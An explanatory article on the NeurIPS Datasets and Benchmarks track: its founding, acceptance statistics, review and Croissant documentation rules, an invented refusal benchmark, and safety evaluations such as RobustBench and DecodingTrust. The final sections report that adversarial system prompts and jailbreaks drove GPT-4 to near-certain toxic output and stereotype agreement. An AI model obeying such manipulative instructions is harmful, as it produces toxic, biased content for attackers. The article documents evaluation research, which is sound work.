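# The NeurIPS Datasets and Benchmarks Track as a Venue for AI Safety Evaluation

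## What is the track, and why did NeurIPS create it?

The Datasets and Benchmarks track of NeurIPS, the largest machine learning conference, publishes papers whose main contribution is a dataset or a way of testing AI systems. NeurIPS opened the track in 2021 and renamed it Evaluations and Datasets for 2026. Although safety was not among the reasons for founding the track, researchers have used it to publish many tests of whether AI systems withstand attacks, answer truthfully, refuse harmful requests or have abilities that could do serious damage.

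NeurIPS, short for Neural Information Processing Systems, is an annual conference on machine learning, the branch of computer science in which programs learn from data instead of following rules written by a programmer. It began in Denver in November 1987 with around 600 scientists and 90 papers, according to *NeurIPS 2026*, an article by Sokolov and Kogan (2026) for the computing company Nebius. The programme now includes invited talks, tutorials, workshops and a trade exhibition, but its core is refereed papers, which authors present in short talks or beside posters. Attendance was 1,354 in 2010. For 2025, NeurIPS (2025) reported about 26,000 registrations, 21,575 submitted papers and 5,290 accepted ones. Sokolov and Kogan counted 7,896 papers in the main track of NeurIPS in 2026, against 6,352 at ICML and 5,355 at ICLR, the field's two other major conferences.

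In most sciences, researchers present work in progress at conferences and later publish the paper that counts in a journal. In machine learning, conference reviewers judge complete papers within a few months, and the proceedings are the final, citable publication. The field also has good journals, but some of their authors come to conferences to reach an audience. In 2026, NeurIPS featured 88 papers that three journals had already accepted, with the stated purpose of giving them more visibility and discussion (NeurIPS, 2026). Most authors also post their manuscripts online as preprints, without peer review, so conference acceptance often certifies work that colleagues have already read. Researchers need these acceptances to get jobs and grants, so what conferences accept has considerable influence on what researchers choose to work on.

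A track is a stream of submissions with its own call for papers, chairs and criteria. The main track of NeurIPS takes general papers and has historically centred on new algorithms and theory. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI systems. For example, they might run two image classifiers on the same few thousand labelled photographs and count the correct answers. NeurIPS (2026) counts user studies, audits and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system misbehave) as evaluations too, and treats benchmarks as the standardised, reusable kind.

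A safety evaluation is any test of whether an AI system behaves harmfully, can be made to do so, or has abilities that could cause serious harm. Many safety evaluations are benchmarks, and a typical one is DecodingTrust, by Boxin Wang and colleagues, which the track published in 2023. DecodingTrust tested two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, for toxicity, stereotyping, privacy, fairness, machine ethics and several kinds of robustness, meaning how well a system keeps working when its inputs are unusual or deliberately manipulated. According to its abstract, reprinted in a fact sheet by NeurIPS (2023), the models were easily misled into producing toxic text and leaking private information. GPT-4 usually did better than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks. It did worse against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round a model's restrictions, possibly because it followed the misleading instructions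 more precisely. The paper reports measurements and proposes no new algorithm, and NeurIPS published very few papers of that kind before 2021.

### The founders' case

Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology and Serena Yeung of Stanford University were the track's first chairs. They wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (2021) that in recent years fewer than five accepted papers a year had proposed new datasets, and only about ten had benchmarked algorithms systematically across a wide range of data. For comparison, the conference as a whole accepted 2,905 papers in 2022.

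Vanschoren and Yeung attributed this largely to incentives. A researcher with a new algorithm has to show that it beats older ones, and a top score on one of a few famous datasets helps to get the paper accepted. Results on a little-known dataset from real use are harder to publish, so the field comes to place less value on them and on the work of building such datasets. Algorithm designers then often can't find better data and use whatever is convenient. Vanschoren and Yeung said this leads to algorithms tested only on toy problems, biased models, misleading results and public criticism of the field.

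NeurIPS had also written its review guidelines with algorithms in mind, and they suited datasets badly. One obstacle was double-blind review, in which authors and reviewers don't know each other's identities. Authors cannot always move a dataset to an anonymous platform, and hosting it on their own website identifies them. Reviewers of a dataset also have to ask questions that rarely arise with an algorithm, such as how the authors collected the data, whether the data are intrinsically biased, and whether they will remain accessible.

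Vanschoren and Yeung proposed the new track as an "incubator" for such work. It would use single-blind review, in which the reviewers know who the authors are. With each paper, authors would submit documentation of how they had gathered and organised the data, what the data contained, how to use them ethically, and who would maintain them. Authors could host the data anywhere but would remain responsible for keeping them accessible and for dealing with any violation of rights.

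NeurIPS could have amended the main track's guidelines instead, and it did keep that track open to datasets and benchmarks. The call for papers (NeurIPS, 2021) allowed authors to submit such work to either track, but not both at once, and advised them to consider which kind of review suited their main contribution. The organisers also expected the new track to make papers easier to find for people looking for data. Vanschoren and Yeung thought that dataset journals such as Nature's *Scientific Data* did not focus enough on how data relate to machine learning. Broad surveys of the field, such as the AI Index, did not concentrate on new experiments.

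The counts of fewer than five and about ten papers are weak evidence because Vanschoren and Yeung did not list the papers or say how many similar ones NeurIPS had rejected. The figures therefore cannot show whether reviewers were hostile to such papers or authors did not submit them. Vanschoren and Yeung blamed the guidelines only "partially". A year later, Thomas, Ghadiyaram and Vanschoren (2022) made the same argument in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2022 Datasets & Benchmarks Track*, writing that data work was harder to publish because conferences had designed their incentives and processes for research on algorithms and models. They did not give a breakdown either. What happened when the track opened is better evidence.

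### The first year and the proceedings

The 2021 call set two deadlines, 7 June and 27 August, to allow what the organisers called near-continuous submission. Decisions followed on 28 July and 8 October. Authors could resubmit a paper rejected in the first round to the second if they had addressed all the major criticisms, and new reviewers would read it.

Over the two rounds, the track received 484 papers and accepted 174 (36%), according to *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021). The review process involved 548 reviewers and 33 area chairs, the researchers who oversee the reviews of a group of papers and recommend decisions. The track accepted more than ten times the number of papers that the founders had counted before, which was about fifteen a year. Some of the accepted papers would presumably have appeared at another conference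 or in a journal, so the track did not prompt all of this work. But many people were evidently doing it, and NeurIPS had been publishing very little of it.

The chairs gave a rough breakdown by topic:

| Topic of accepted papers, 2021 | Approximate share |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 20% |
| Natural language processing | 15% |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and reward) and simulated environments | 15% |
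| Meta-analyses, ethics and explainability | 15% |
| Speech recognition | 7% |
| Multimodal data, such as images with text | 6% |
| Other | 22% |

By their estimate 55% of the papers introduced datasets, 20% introduced benchmarks and 25% combined the two.

The track's 2021 papers appeared in a separate volume, the *Proceedings of the Neural Information Processing Systems Track on Datasets and Benchmarks*, which NeurIPS hosted next to the main proceedings. Because proceedings are the field's publication of record, a separate volume can easily look like a lesser one. The arrangement lasted one year. Thomas and colleagues still announced separate proceedings when they invited submissions for 2022, but by the time the chairs published the results, the NeurIPS board had agreed to one set for the whole conference. NeurIPS (2022) explained that the track's papers would be labeled in the proceedings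 to make them easy to find, and that poster sessions would mix them with the rest. The track's papers have appeared in the main proceedings ever since, and the NeurIPS (2026) call for papers continues this arrangement.

### Submissions and acceptance rates

| Year | Submissions | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Main-track acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | |
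| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 26.1% |
| 2024 | 1,820 | 460 | 25.3% | 25.8% |
| 2025 | 1,995 | | | |
| 2026 | | | | |

(A blank cell means that no reliable figure is available.)

The figures for 2021 and 2022 come from the track's chairs, those for 2023 and 2024 from NeurIPS's fact sheets (2023, 2024), and the number of submissions for 2025 from NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025). The chairs reported 447 submissions for 2022, but the 2023 fact sheet lists 487. The lower number is very likely right, because only it fits that year's 163 acceptances and the 36.46% acceptance rate the chairs published.

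Submissions fell by 8% in the track's second year, more than doubled in 2023, and rose by 84% in 2024 and 10% in 2025. This growth was less regular than NeurIPS described when it looked back on the 2025 cycle and said submissions had doubled annually through 2024. The fall in 2022 may not reflect a loss of interest, because the first year had two rounds and its total of 484 may count papers twice if they were rejected and resubmitted.

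The jump in 2023 came in the first submission cycle after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. The organisers do not attribute the jump to ChatGPT, and the timing alone cannot establish that it was the cause. But the track's subject matter also shifted toward language models. Natural language processing made up about 8% of accepted papers in 2022, while the 2025 chairs highlighted an increased focus on evaluating large language models. They also reported that 84% of the papers accepted in 2025 introduced new datasets as part of a benchmark or evaluation.

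The track became harder to get into as submissions grew. It accepted more than a third of papers during its first two years and a quarter in 2024, almost exactly the main track's rate. The chairs described that match as a first step in aligning the two tracks' standards. Submissions quadrupled between 2022 and 2024, so the number of accepted papers still nearly tripled, and by 2024 the track accounted for about a tenth of all papers NeurIPS accepted. The number of reviewers for the track grew from 548 in 2021 to 2,680 in 2025.

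### Safety in the founding documents

The word "safety" does not appear in the founding announcement, the 2021 call for papers or the chairs' two reports on that year's accepted papers. *Updates on the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren, Xenochristou and Yeung, 2021) groups the papers from the first round under five headings, including "Meta-analysis and AI Fairness", with seven papers, but none for safety. The papers include work on mammograms, mouse behaviour and traffic signals, as well as a Romanian leaderboard.

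Several of the founders' concerns overlap with safety. They worried that biased data would produce biased models, asked authors to explain how others could use a dataset responsibly, and hoped for papers on societal impact. In the call, they promised a programme committee with expertise in data ethics and social science as well as machine learning, and an ethics review for papers that reviewers flagged. They were thinking mostly of harms that come from the data: unfair treatment of the people a dataset describes or leaves out, and false conclusions drawn from a poor sample. Their one exception to open access reflected the same concern. Authors could restrict a dataset to users with credentials if the public good required it, and the example in the call was ethically sensitive medical data. Nobody discussed datasets from which a reader or a model might learn to do something dangerous.

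Under a broad definition of safety evaluation, the track published such work from the start, though not under that name. Q-Pain, a paper in the first round, introduced questions for measuring social bias in decisions about pain management. It fits the definition because it tests for a harmful behavior, recommending less pain relief for some groups of patients.

The founders' argument also applies, almost unchanged, to safety evaluation. A paper showing that a model leaks private data or can be jailbroken usually proposes no algorithm and beats no earlier score, so reviewers using criteria designed for algorithms have little to reward. The 2021 call expressly welcomed systematic analyses of existing systems on novel datasets, provided they yielded important new insight. DecodingTrust, which appeared two years later, fits that description. In its 2026 scope for the track, NeurIPS now lists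 safety, along with fairness and robustness, among the claims that a dataset may be meant to support.

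## How does the track review a submission, and what has changed since 2021?

Authors who say that their dataset measures safety now have to explain what they mean by that. Since 2026, NeurIPS has required authors to state their evaluative claims, which are the statements about AI systems that they want a dataset or test to support, along with the assumptions under which those claims hold and their limits. Authors can no longer release a large collection of data and leave readers to find a use for it. NeurIPS gave that as an example of a submission that reviewers would lack enough basis to judge.

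The requirement follows from how the 2026 chairs define evaluation. Their definition includes all processes, practices, tools and resources "for making evaluative claims about AI/ML systems", so auditing and red-teaming methods qualify alongside datasets. NeurIPS (2025) had described the track's scope as data-centric machine learning research. Under that description, a team that had red-teamed a chatbot would probably have had to present the work as a dataset, a benchmark or an analysis of systems on new data, whereas it can now submit the red-teaming method itself.

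Authors can still submit training datasets if they show that the data improves results on some evaluation. In its answers to authors' questions, NeurIPS (2026) lists robustness, fairness, privacy and alignment among the qualities that such data might improve, and rules out papers that only assert a dataset's potential.

### The 2026 process, step by step

Authors first choose between the track and the main track. As in 2021, they should choose by their main contribution and can submit to only one, and they can't switch later. NeurIPS gives the example of a paper that tests language models on legal tasks with the help of expert lawyers. The paper belongs in the track if its contribution is the test and what it reveals about reliability. It may belong in the main track if the tests are meant to show that a newly adapted model reasons better about law. By the same logic, a new defence against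 jailbreaks would go to the main track even if its authors tested it thoroughly.

Authors then pick one of eight contribution types. Five cover evaluations: benchmarks, methodology and metrics, software tools, audits and replications of earlier evaluations, and studies of people interacting with AI. The other three cover datasets, their documentation, and analyses centred on data. NeurIPS (2026) tells reviewers to treat the type as a guide to the paper's framing, but each type also has its own mandatory checks. Red-teaming falls under human interaction, so reviewers must look for approval from an institutional review board, the committee that vets research on people, and confirmation that the authors paid participants fairly. Those checks suit a study in which paid testers attack a chatbot but have little bearing on red-teaming by another language model, which authors could presumably submit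 as methodology or as a benchmark.

The deadline for the paper, data and code was 6 May 2026, and authors had to submit all three in final form. Anyone introducing a new dataset also had to upload a Croissant file, which describes the dataset in enough detail for software to load it. Its core fields include the dataset's name, licence, web address, files and internal structure. NeurIPS (2026) prefers four hosting sites (Hugging Face, Kaggle, OpenML and Harvard Dataverse), all of which generate these fields automatically. Authors have to add the Responsible AI fields themselves:

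| Responsible AI field | What authors provide |
|---|---|
| Limitations | Gaps in the data, and uses they advise against |
| Biases | Groups or situations that are over- or under-represented |
| Personal or sensitive information | Any data on health, religion, age, location and so on |
| Use cases | The concept the data should measure, evidence that they do, and uses with and without such evidence |
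| Social impact | Likely benefits, risks of misuse, and precautions |
| Synthetic data | Whether a machine generated any of the content |
| Source datasets | Links to any data from which they derived the new set |
| Provenance | How they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, and who or what did the work |

The track began requiring these fields in 2026. *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026* (Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues, 2026) justifies them as a way to reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions.

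The use cases field is the most demanding for a safety evaluation because it concerns construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what its authors say it measures. The instructions for NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online form for completing the fields, list acceptable kinds of evidence, such as benchmark results across several models, expert checks of the correct answers, human baselines and independent audits. Results across several models are weak evidence by themselves because a test can reliably separate models on the wrong property. The instructions also call for a list of plausible uses that the authors have not validated, such as using a text collection built to measure diversity for safety red-teaming.

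After the deadline, the organisers rejected without review any submission that clearly lacked a valid Croissant file. For the rest, software generated a report from the file and posted it on the paper's page on OpenReview, the reviewing website. The report shows whether the data link works, whether the host is valid, and whether the core and Responsible AI fields are present. Reviewers must also read the entries. They can leave small faults for the authors to fix in their reply, but should report serious gaps to the area chair. Placeholder text can lead to rejection without further review.

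Reviewers had from 29 May to 25 June to assess submissions on quality, clarity, significance and originality, the same four criteria as in the main track, with guidance for each contribution type. For a benchmark, quality means rigorous task design, item selection and test set-up. Reviewers also consider whether the authors have dealt adequately with saturation, which occurs when models score so high that the test no longer separates them. A paper is clear if another team could re-run the benchmark from it. A significant benchmark fills a real gap or allows reliable comparison, and an original one may have a new task design or expose a property of existing benchmarks. Authors don't have to beat an earlier result.

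Reviewers may not use language models or AI agents for any part of the review. The main track ran an experiment with approved language-model support in 2026, but the Evaluations and Datasets track did not take part. NeurIPS said it banned these tools because submissions are confidential and there is no settled practice for using them. If organisers find serious violations, they can reject the offending reviewer's own papers.

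A reviewer should call for a separate ethics review only if the work appears to raise an issue under the NeurIPS code of ethics and the reviewer does not feel able to judge its severity or suggest a remedy. One example in the guidelines is a dataset for testing child-safety guardrails that seems to lack proper access controls. An ethics reviewer may then comment, and the authors, the other reviewers and the area chair can read the comments. This saves specialists' time, but a reviewer who confidently misjudges a hazard will not request an ethics review, although another reviewer of the same paper might.

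Authors received their reviews on 22 July and had five days to reply. They then discussed the paper with reviewers and the area chair until 3 August, after which reviewers and the area chair continued the discussion without them for a week. Area chairs wrote their recommendations by 17 August and settled decisions with the senior area chairs, who oversee their work. NeurIPS announced the results on 24 September. It publishes the reviews of accepted papers without the reviewers' names.

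### How the rules changed

| | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anonymity | Single-blind | Single-blind or double-blind, as authors chose | Double-blind by default; single-blind for datasets that authors cannot anonymise |
| Data hosting | Any host, with a maintenance plan | A dedicated data site, or another host if the data need it | As in 2025 |
| Documentation | A supplement, with several recommended formats | Croissant file | Croissant file with Responsible AI fields |
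| Code | Open source where the work needs it | Executable code at submission | Compulsory for reusable software, encouraged otherwise |
| Public release of data | Preferably before the conference; in select cases up to a year after the submission deadline | By the deadline for final papers | As in 2025 |
| Scope | Datasets, benchmarks, and related tools and analyses | Data-centric machine learning, including open-source libraries | Evaluation as a subject of study, with datasets tied to evaluative claims |

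The 2026 chairs made double-blind review the default, reversing the policy Vanschoren and Yeung had set, because many papers within the broader scope contain no dataset. They kept an exception for datasets that authors cannot anonymise. Reviewers who don't know that a benchmark comes from a famous laboratory cannot give it credit for that. However, the instructions for benchmarks are inconsistent. NeurIPS told reviewers that benchmark papers must always be double-blind, but in the call for papers it asked authors only to make their best effort at anonymity where, for example, an existing codebase identifies them.

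The track has also become less open during review. In 2021, NeurIPS made submissions and reviews public while review was under way so that anyone could comment. Under double-blind review, the public now sees them only after the decisions.

NeurIPS used to trust authors' promises about their data, but now checks the data at submission. It began encouraging Croissant files in 2024, but *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* (Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, 2025) reports that the software was immature and many authors found the work burdensome. By 2025 the main hosting sites could produce the files automatically, and the chairs made them compulsory. NeurIPS could then reject a paper without review if the file was invalid or the data were inaccessible. It also set stricter release dates, and it allows only narrow exceptions for sensitive data and private test items.

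By contrast, NeurIPS relaxed its rules on code in 2026. A paper that analyses existing evaluations no longer needs to include code if reviewers can assess its claims without it. It is again unclear whether benchmark papers must include code. The call for papers lists a "benchmark suite" among the works that require code at submission, but the guidelines for reviewing benchmark papers only strongly encourage code and allow authors to justify leaving it out, so submitting it is the safer choice.

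### Choosing among papers with similar scores

Reviewers must still decide which of the papers that pass the stricter entry check are best. In their account of the 2025 cycle, the chairs wrote that a dataset submission is less often "technically incorrect" than a paper about methods or algorithms (NeurIPS). A collection of 5,000 labelled X-rays may be dull or redundant, but it is hard to call it wrong in the way that a mathematical proof can be wrong. Judging a dataset's worth is subjective, and the chairs pointed out that a dataset for a small research area may be as valuable as one for a popular problem.

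They thought that these factors could push scores higher and closer together than in the main track, leaving area chairs to choose between papers with the same average but very different merits. So they asked senior area chairs to rank their assigned papers after discussion with the area chairs. Senior area chairs also had to describe in detail the merits of any paper that scored below the track's average of 4.25 on a scale of 1 to 6. Senior area chairs had ranked papers in 2024 too, but had explained their rankings in live meetings instead of on a form.

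The track had 41 senior area chairs for 1,995 submissions in 2025, or about 49 papers each. With that many papers to rank, they depend heavily on what the reviewers and area chairs noticed, so their rankings can break ties but can't account for flaws that nobody found. The track's chairs also said they wanted to describe the criteria of impact and scientific relevance better in future years, which suggests that reviewers had been interpreting them in their own ways.

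Reviewers can easily check the arithmetic in a safety benchmark. For example, if a model refuses 270 of 300 harmful requests, its refusal rate is 90%. It is harder to judge whether a 90% refusal rate on those requests is strong evidence about the model's safety, and a mistake in that judgment seldom looks like a technical error.

### The 2025 survey

After announcing the 2025 decisions, the chairs ran an anonymous survey and received 851 responses from authors and 155 from reviewers (NeurIPS). Most authors (82%) reported a smooth experience with the new hosting rules, while 16% had difficulties, commonly with datasets of a terabyte or more or with hosting sites that had problems near the deadline. Sixty-three percent rated the rules effective or very effective at improving standards.

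Authors were less satisfied with the reviews. Of those who responded, 58% agreed that the new requirements had made reviewing fairer or more thorough, 15% saw little effect, and 25% said that review quality needed to improve. Their complaints included reviewers who barely engaged with replies, AI-generated feedback, and a preference for new methods over real-world impact. The founders had opened the track partly to avoid that preference.

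Most reviewers (77%) found the datasets easy to access, while about 10% had difficulties, mostly with broken links and very large files. The automated reports were new that year, and 69% of reviewers found them useful or very useful. But 11% judged the submission from the paper alone, without inspecting the dataset directly.

That 11% amounts to about 17 people, and the respondents were only about 6% of the track's 2,680 reviewers. The true share may well be higher, because conscientious reviewers are probably more likely to answer a survey and some people will not admit to skipping the data. Skipping the data is a serious omission when reviewing a safety benchmark, because a paper might show six of its prompts, and a reviewer who reads only those cannot tell whether the others are ambiguous, repetitive or harmless.

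The chairs also acknowledged that the reviewer pool was limited in its diversity and its coverage of specialised fields. They said submissions were spreading into science, medicine, multimodal data and the evaluation of language models, and that every paper needs experts in its subject as well as in data-centric machine learning. They did not mention safety separately, but reviewing a test of whether a model gives dangerous chemistry advice requires someone who can recognise such advice, and a general machine learning reviewer usually can't.

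### Did the rules change what authors document?

The best available comparison suggests that they did. *On the Readiness of Scientific Data Papers* (Giner-Miguelez, Gómez and Cabot, 2024) compares 4,041 papers published between 2015 and mid-2023 in two data journals, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*, with 232 papers from the track's first three years that presented only a dataset. Software built around a language model checked whether each paper covered a set of topics that machine learning researchers want documented. For the track's papers, the check included the documentation supplements, which 91% of them had.

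| Topic documented | The track | Data journals |
|---|---|---|
| Limits to generalisation | 65.1% | 8.1% |
| Social concerns, such as bias and privacy | 58.4% | 12.4% |
| Maintenance policy | 53.9% | 0.4% |
| Profile of the people whom the data describe | 37.6% | 64.2% |
| Profile of the team that collected the data | 2.6% | 3.9% |
| Profile of the annotators who labelled the data | 2.2% | 3.6% |

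(The journal figures for social concerns and for the people described cover only datasets about people, and those for annotators only datasets with annotation.)

The gap on limits to generalisation is large even against the better journal. These limits were covered in 12.4% of *Scientific Data* papers and 0.7% of *Data in Brief* papers. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues attribute much of the difference to submission guidelines, and their journal results support this. Nearly all the journal papers covered the topics that the journals explicitly requested, with 97% covering recommended uses, for example.

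However, the comparison doesn't include papers from before the track existed, when machine learning researchers may already have documented limits more often than biologists or geologists. The sample also ends before Croissant files became compulsory, so it bears only on the 2021 requirement for a documentation supplement. The track's 2025 submissions are better evidence that compulsion matters. Nearly all authors supplied the required Croissant file, but very few filled in the optional Responsible AI fields.

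The figure of about 2% for annotators is troubling for safety work because people disagree about whether an answer is harmful, and their judgements may vary with their background. Readers therefore need to know who did the labelling. Under the 2026 rules, authors have to describe the annotators in the provenance field.

### Documentation and quality

Giner-Miguelez and colleagues counted a topic as documented even if the authors had covered it briefly or incompletely. A sentence such as "our data may not generalise to other settings" could therefore count towards the 65%. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (Winata, Anugraha and colleagues, 2025) objects to the track's rules on similar grounds, arguing that they make datasets more transparent without measuring their quality. Authors can give vague answers, and reviewers often lack the time or guidance to interpret them. Reviewers may then judge a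 dataset by what they can easily see, such as its size or the number of languages.

Winata and colleagues propose DataRubrics, a scoring guide whose ten dimensions include the source of the data, the expertise of annotators, the instructions they received and the checks on their work. People or language models can apply the guide, and they must cite a passage in the paper to justify each label. To try it out, experts annotated 100 accepted and rejected submissions to the track from 2022 to 2024, and a second expert checked each annotation.

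Accepted and rejected papers reported guidelines for data collection at similar rates. Winata and colleagues took this as a sign that NeurIPS enforces its standards even among papers it rejects. The result fits their own objection at least as well, because if both groups document their data equally, reviewers aren't using documentation to separate good submissions from bad ones. With only 100 papers across several decision categories, neither reading is secure.

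Winata and colleagues also re-examined 100 of the annotations with the help of a language model and found that 26% were still wrong after the second expert's check. Many of the errors were about whether people or a model had produced a dataset's labels. This error rate is a problem for DataRubrics, because both experts had a detailed guide, and for the track, because ordinary reviewers have less time and no such guide. Winata and colleagues conclude that language models should help reviewers, which the track's 2026 ban rules out.

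The 2026 rules partly answer the objection. NeurIPS now asks for evidence of construct validity as well as description, which gives reviewers something specific to challenge. But the automated report shows only whether the field is present. Reviewers must still judge the evidence themselves, without a scoring guide and with the gaps in expertise that the chairs described.

### An invented example: a refusal benchmark with 400 prompts

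Suppose that three researchers want to measure how often chatbots refuse harmful requests. They assemble 300 harmful prompts in ten categories, such as fraud and weapons, and 100 harmless prompts that look suspicious, such as a question about how to kill a process on a computer. A language model labels each answer as a refusal or not. The researchers test twelve chatbots. (The benchmark and all its numbers are made up; the checks are those of 2026.)

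Their main contribution is the test, so they choose the track and the type for benchmarks. They take their names off the paper and the code. Hugging Face requires data to be public at submission, so they put the prompts on Kaggle, where they can give reviewers a private link. They check that the Kaggle page doesn't identify them. Kaggle generates the core Croissant fields.

They then fill in the Responsible AI fields. Under limitations, they write that every prompt is a single message in English and that nobody should use the set for training. Under biases, they report that the three of them wrote the labelling instructions and share a nationality and a discipline. They disclose that a language model drafted 250 of the prompts, and name the model and version. Under social impact, they note that the prompts request harmful information but contain none.

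The use-case field takes them longest to fill in. Their first draft says the benchmark "measures the safety of chatbots", which they cannot support. They change this to say that it measures the share of direct, single-message harmful requests in English that a chatbot refuses. As evidence, they report that the automatic labels matched their own on 184 of 200 answers, or 92%. They list resistance to jailbreaks and readiness for public release as uses for which they have no evidence.

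The automated report shows a working link, a valid host and no missing fields. The result would have been the same if the labels had matched on only 120 answers, or if the researchers had kept their first draft.

One reviewer opens the dataset and asks whether 300 harmful prompts are enough to rank twelve chatbots. The researchers had written that a chatbot with a 92% refusal rate was safer than one with 90%. If the prompts are a random sample of such requests, the standard error of a 90% rate is the square root of 0.9 × 0.1 / 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. The 95% margin is then about 3.4 points either way, or about 11 points within a category of 30 prompts. Comparing the two chatbots prompt by prompt might give a more precise answer, but the researchers haven't done so.

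They would like to add 600 prompts, but NeurIPS may remove a paper if its dataset changes after the deadline in a way that invalidates the reviews. So they use their five days to narrow the claim. They now say that the benchmark can separate chatbots that differ widely, and that the results by category are only exploratory. They also run the comparison prompt by prompt and report the result.

A second reviewer worries that the weapons prompts might help someone plan an attack, can't judge how serious the risk is, and flags the paper for ethics review. The ethics reviewer finds that the prompts contain no technical detail and recommends a clearer warning on the dataset's page. The third reviewer likes the idea and gives the paper a 5 without opening the data. The area chair has to weigh that score against the first reviewer's doubts. If the paper is accepted, the researchers have to make all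 400 prompts public by the deadline for the final version.

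## Which tests of robustness, truthfulness and harmful answers has the track published?

In its first year, the track published tests of whether image classifiers withstand attacks and whether game-playing programs behave ethically. From 2023 its main safety papers tested chatbots, and by 2024 several of them dealt mostly with how to grade a chatbot's answers. An attack on an image classifier is easy to judge because the label is either right or wrong, and the hard part is finding a strong enough attack. It is often harder to judge whether a chatbot's answer under attack was harmful.

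### Image classifiers

Deliberate changes to a photograph of a dog, too small for a person to see, can make an image classifier label it a cat. By 2021, more than 3,000 papers had covered such manipulated inputs, and many proposed defences that later attacks broke. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) created *RobustBench* to measure these defences in one standard way.

Their measure is robust accuracy, the share of test images that a classifier labels correctly under every permitted alteration. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes, an attacker could change each pixel's colour values by at most 8/255, about 3% of the full range. Nobody can try every permitted alteration, so testers run an attack and count the images that the classifier still labels correctly, which gives only an upper bound. If a classifier gets 850 of 1,000 unaltered images right and an attack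 makes it mislabel 300 of those, its robust accuracy is at most 55%. A better attack might make it mislabel 400, and the upper bound would drop to 45% although the classifier had not changed.

Croce and colleagues used AutoAttack, which runs four attacks in sequence, each on the images where the earlier ones had failed. By their 2021 paper, their public leaderboard contained more than 120 evaluations. For almost all the models, AutoAttack found lower robustness than the developers had reported. One model had a reported robustness of 52.4%, but AutoAttack reduced this to 18.5%, and a longer run of one of its four attacks reduced it to 7.4%. That attack uses only the model's outputs, so it should not have beaten the other three, which use the model's internals. Croce and colleagues added an automatic warning for any model that shows the same pattern.

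Croce and colleagues also excluded three kinds of classifier, such as those that make random choices, because standard attacks often fail on them even when they aren't robust. This made the scores more reliable but left out any defences of those kinds that do work, a possible bias they acknowledged. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) put the leading scores at around 60% at the time, so the task was far from solved.

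Croce and colleagues warned that a good robustness score does not guarantee that a model is safe in real use, since the tiny pixel changes and common image corruptions used in testing may not represent all realistic threats. For example, a burglar could wear a mask to fool a camera.

### Text games

*What Would Jiminy Cricket Do?* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and colleagues, 2021) tests conduct in 25 text adventure games that Infocom published in the 1980s, in which the player types commands such as "open the door". A team of students spent six months reading more than 400,000 lines of the games' source code and marking every morally significant event. Each mark records whether the event is good or bad, whether it affects the player or others, and how serious it is on a scale of 1 to 3. Killing a person scores 3, theft 2 and trespassing 1.

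An agent's immorality score is the sum of these degrees for everything bad it does to others in one episode. Episodes lasted up to 100 actions for most agents. Hendrycks and colleagues started the agents at five points in each game, making 125 settings in all. They also measured how much of the remaining game score the agent earned.

Hendrycks and colleagues found that the games often rewarded immoral actions, which made up 17.2% of the actions that earned points in walkthroughs by human experts. An agent that learns only from points is therefore not trained to avoid them. The best existing agent had an immorality score of 3.13. The researchers then added a language model that predicted whether each action was immoral and in effect blocked those it flagged. The score fell to 1.90, while the share of the game completed hardly changed (3.68% before and 3.64% after).

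That is a cut of 39%. The paper's text gives 64% at one point, but its tables support the lower number. About half of the fall comes from two games, *Starcross* and *Moonmist*, where the original agent had behaved unusually badly. When the researchers replaced the language model's guesses with their own annotations, the score dropped to 0.13. The veto therefore worked well, and most of the remaining bad behaviour came from the poor moral judgement of the language model, which had answered only 63.4% of a set of hard moral questions correctly.

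The agents were also very poor players, and an agent that makes little progress has few chances to do wrong. The human experts finished every game and had an immorality score of 14.12, far above any agent's. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore also divided immorality by progress. By that measure, the experts scored 0.14, compared with 0.85 for the original agent and 0.52 for the one with the veto. Chatbot tests have the same problem, because a chatbot that is unable to answer a dangerous question looks as safe as one that refuses.

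### Chatbots in 2023

Four of the text-game benchmark's nine authors also worked on *DecodingTrust* (2023), the broad test of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 described earlier. Wang, Chen and colleagues tested the versions that OpenAI released in March 2023. To measure toxicity, they gave the models 1,200 harmless text openings and 1,200 known to provoke toxic continuations, and generated 25 continuations of each. They repeated this with two different system prompts, the standing instructions that a developer gives a chatbot before the user types anything.

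| Model | System prompt | Toxicity probability, harmless openings | Toxicity probability, provocative openings |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | Ordinary | 1.2% | 32% |
| GPT-4 | Ordinary | 0.3% | 31% |
| GPT-3.5 | Adversarial | 99% | 98% |
| GPT-4 | Adversarial | 100% | 100% |

One instruction changed GPT-4 from very safe to not safe at all on the same harmless openings. Wang and colleagues found a similar pattern for stereotypes. They asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to agree or disagree with 1,152 statements about 24 demographic groups. Both models mostly did not agree under ordinary instructions, but agreed much more often when the system prompt told them to be biased. With that prompt, GPT-4 agreed more often than GPT-3.5 on average.

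The severity of this result is debatable. Users of a finished product usually can't change its system prompt, so the result applies mainly to developers who want a toxic chatbot and attackers who find a way to insert instructions. But it does show that a toxicity rate means little unless the testers also report the instructions they used.

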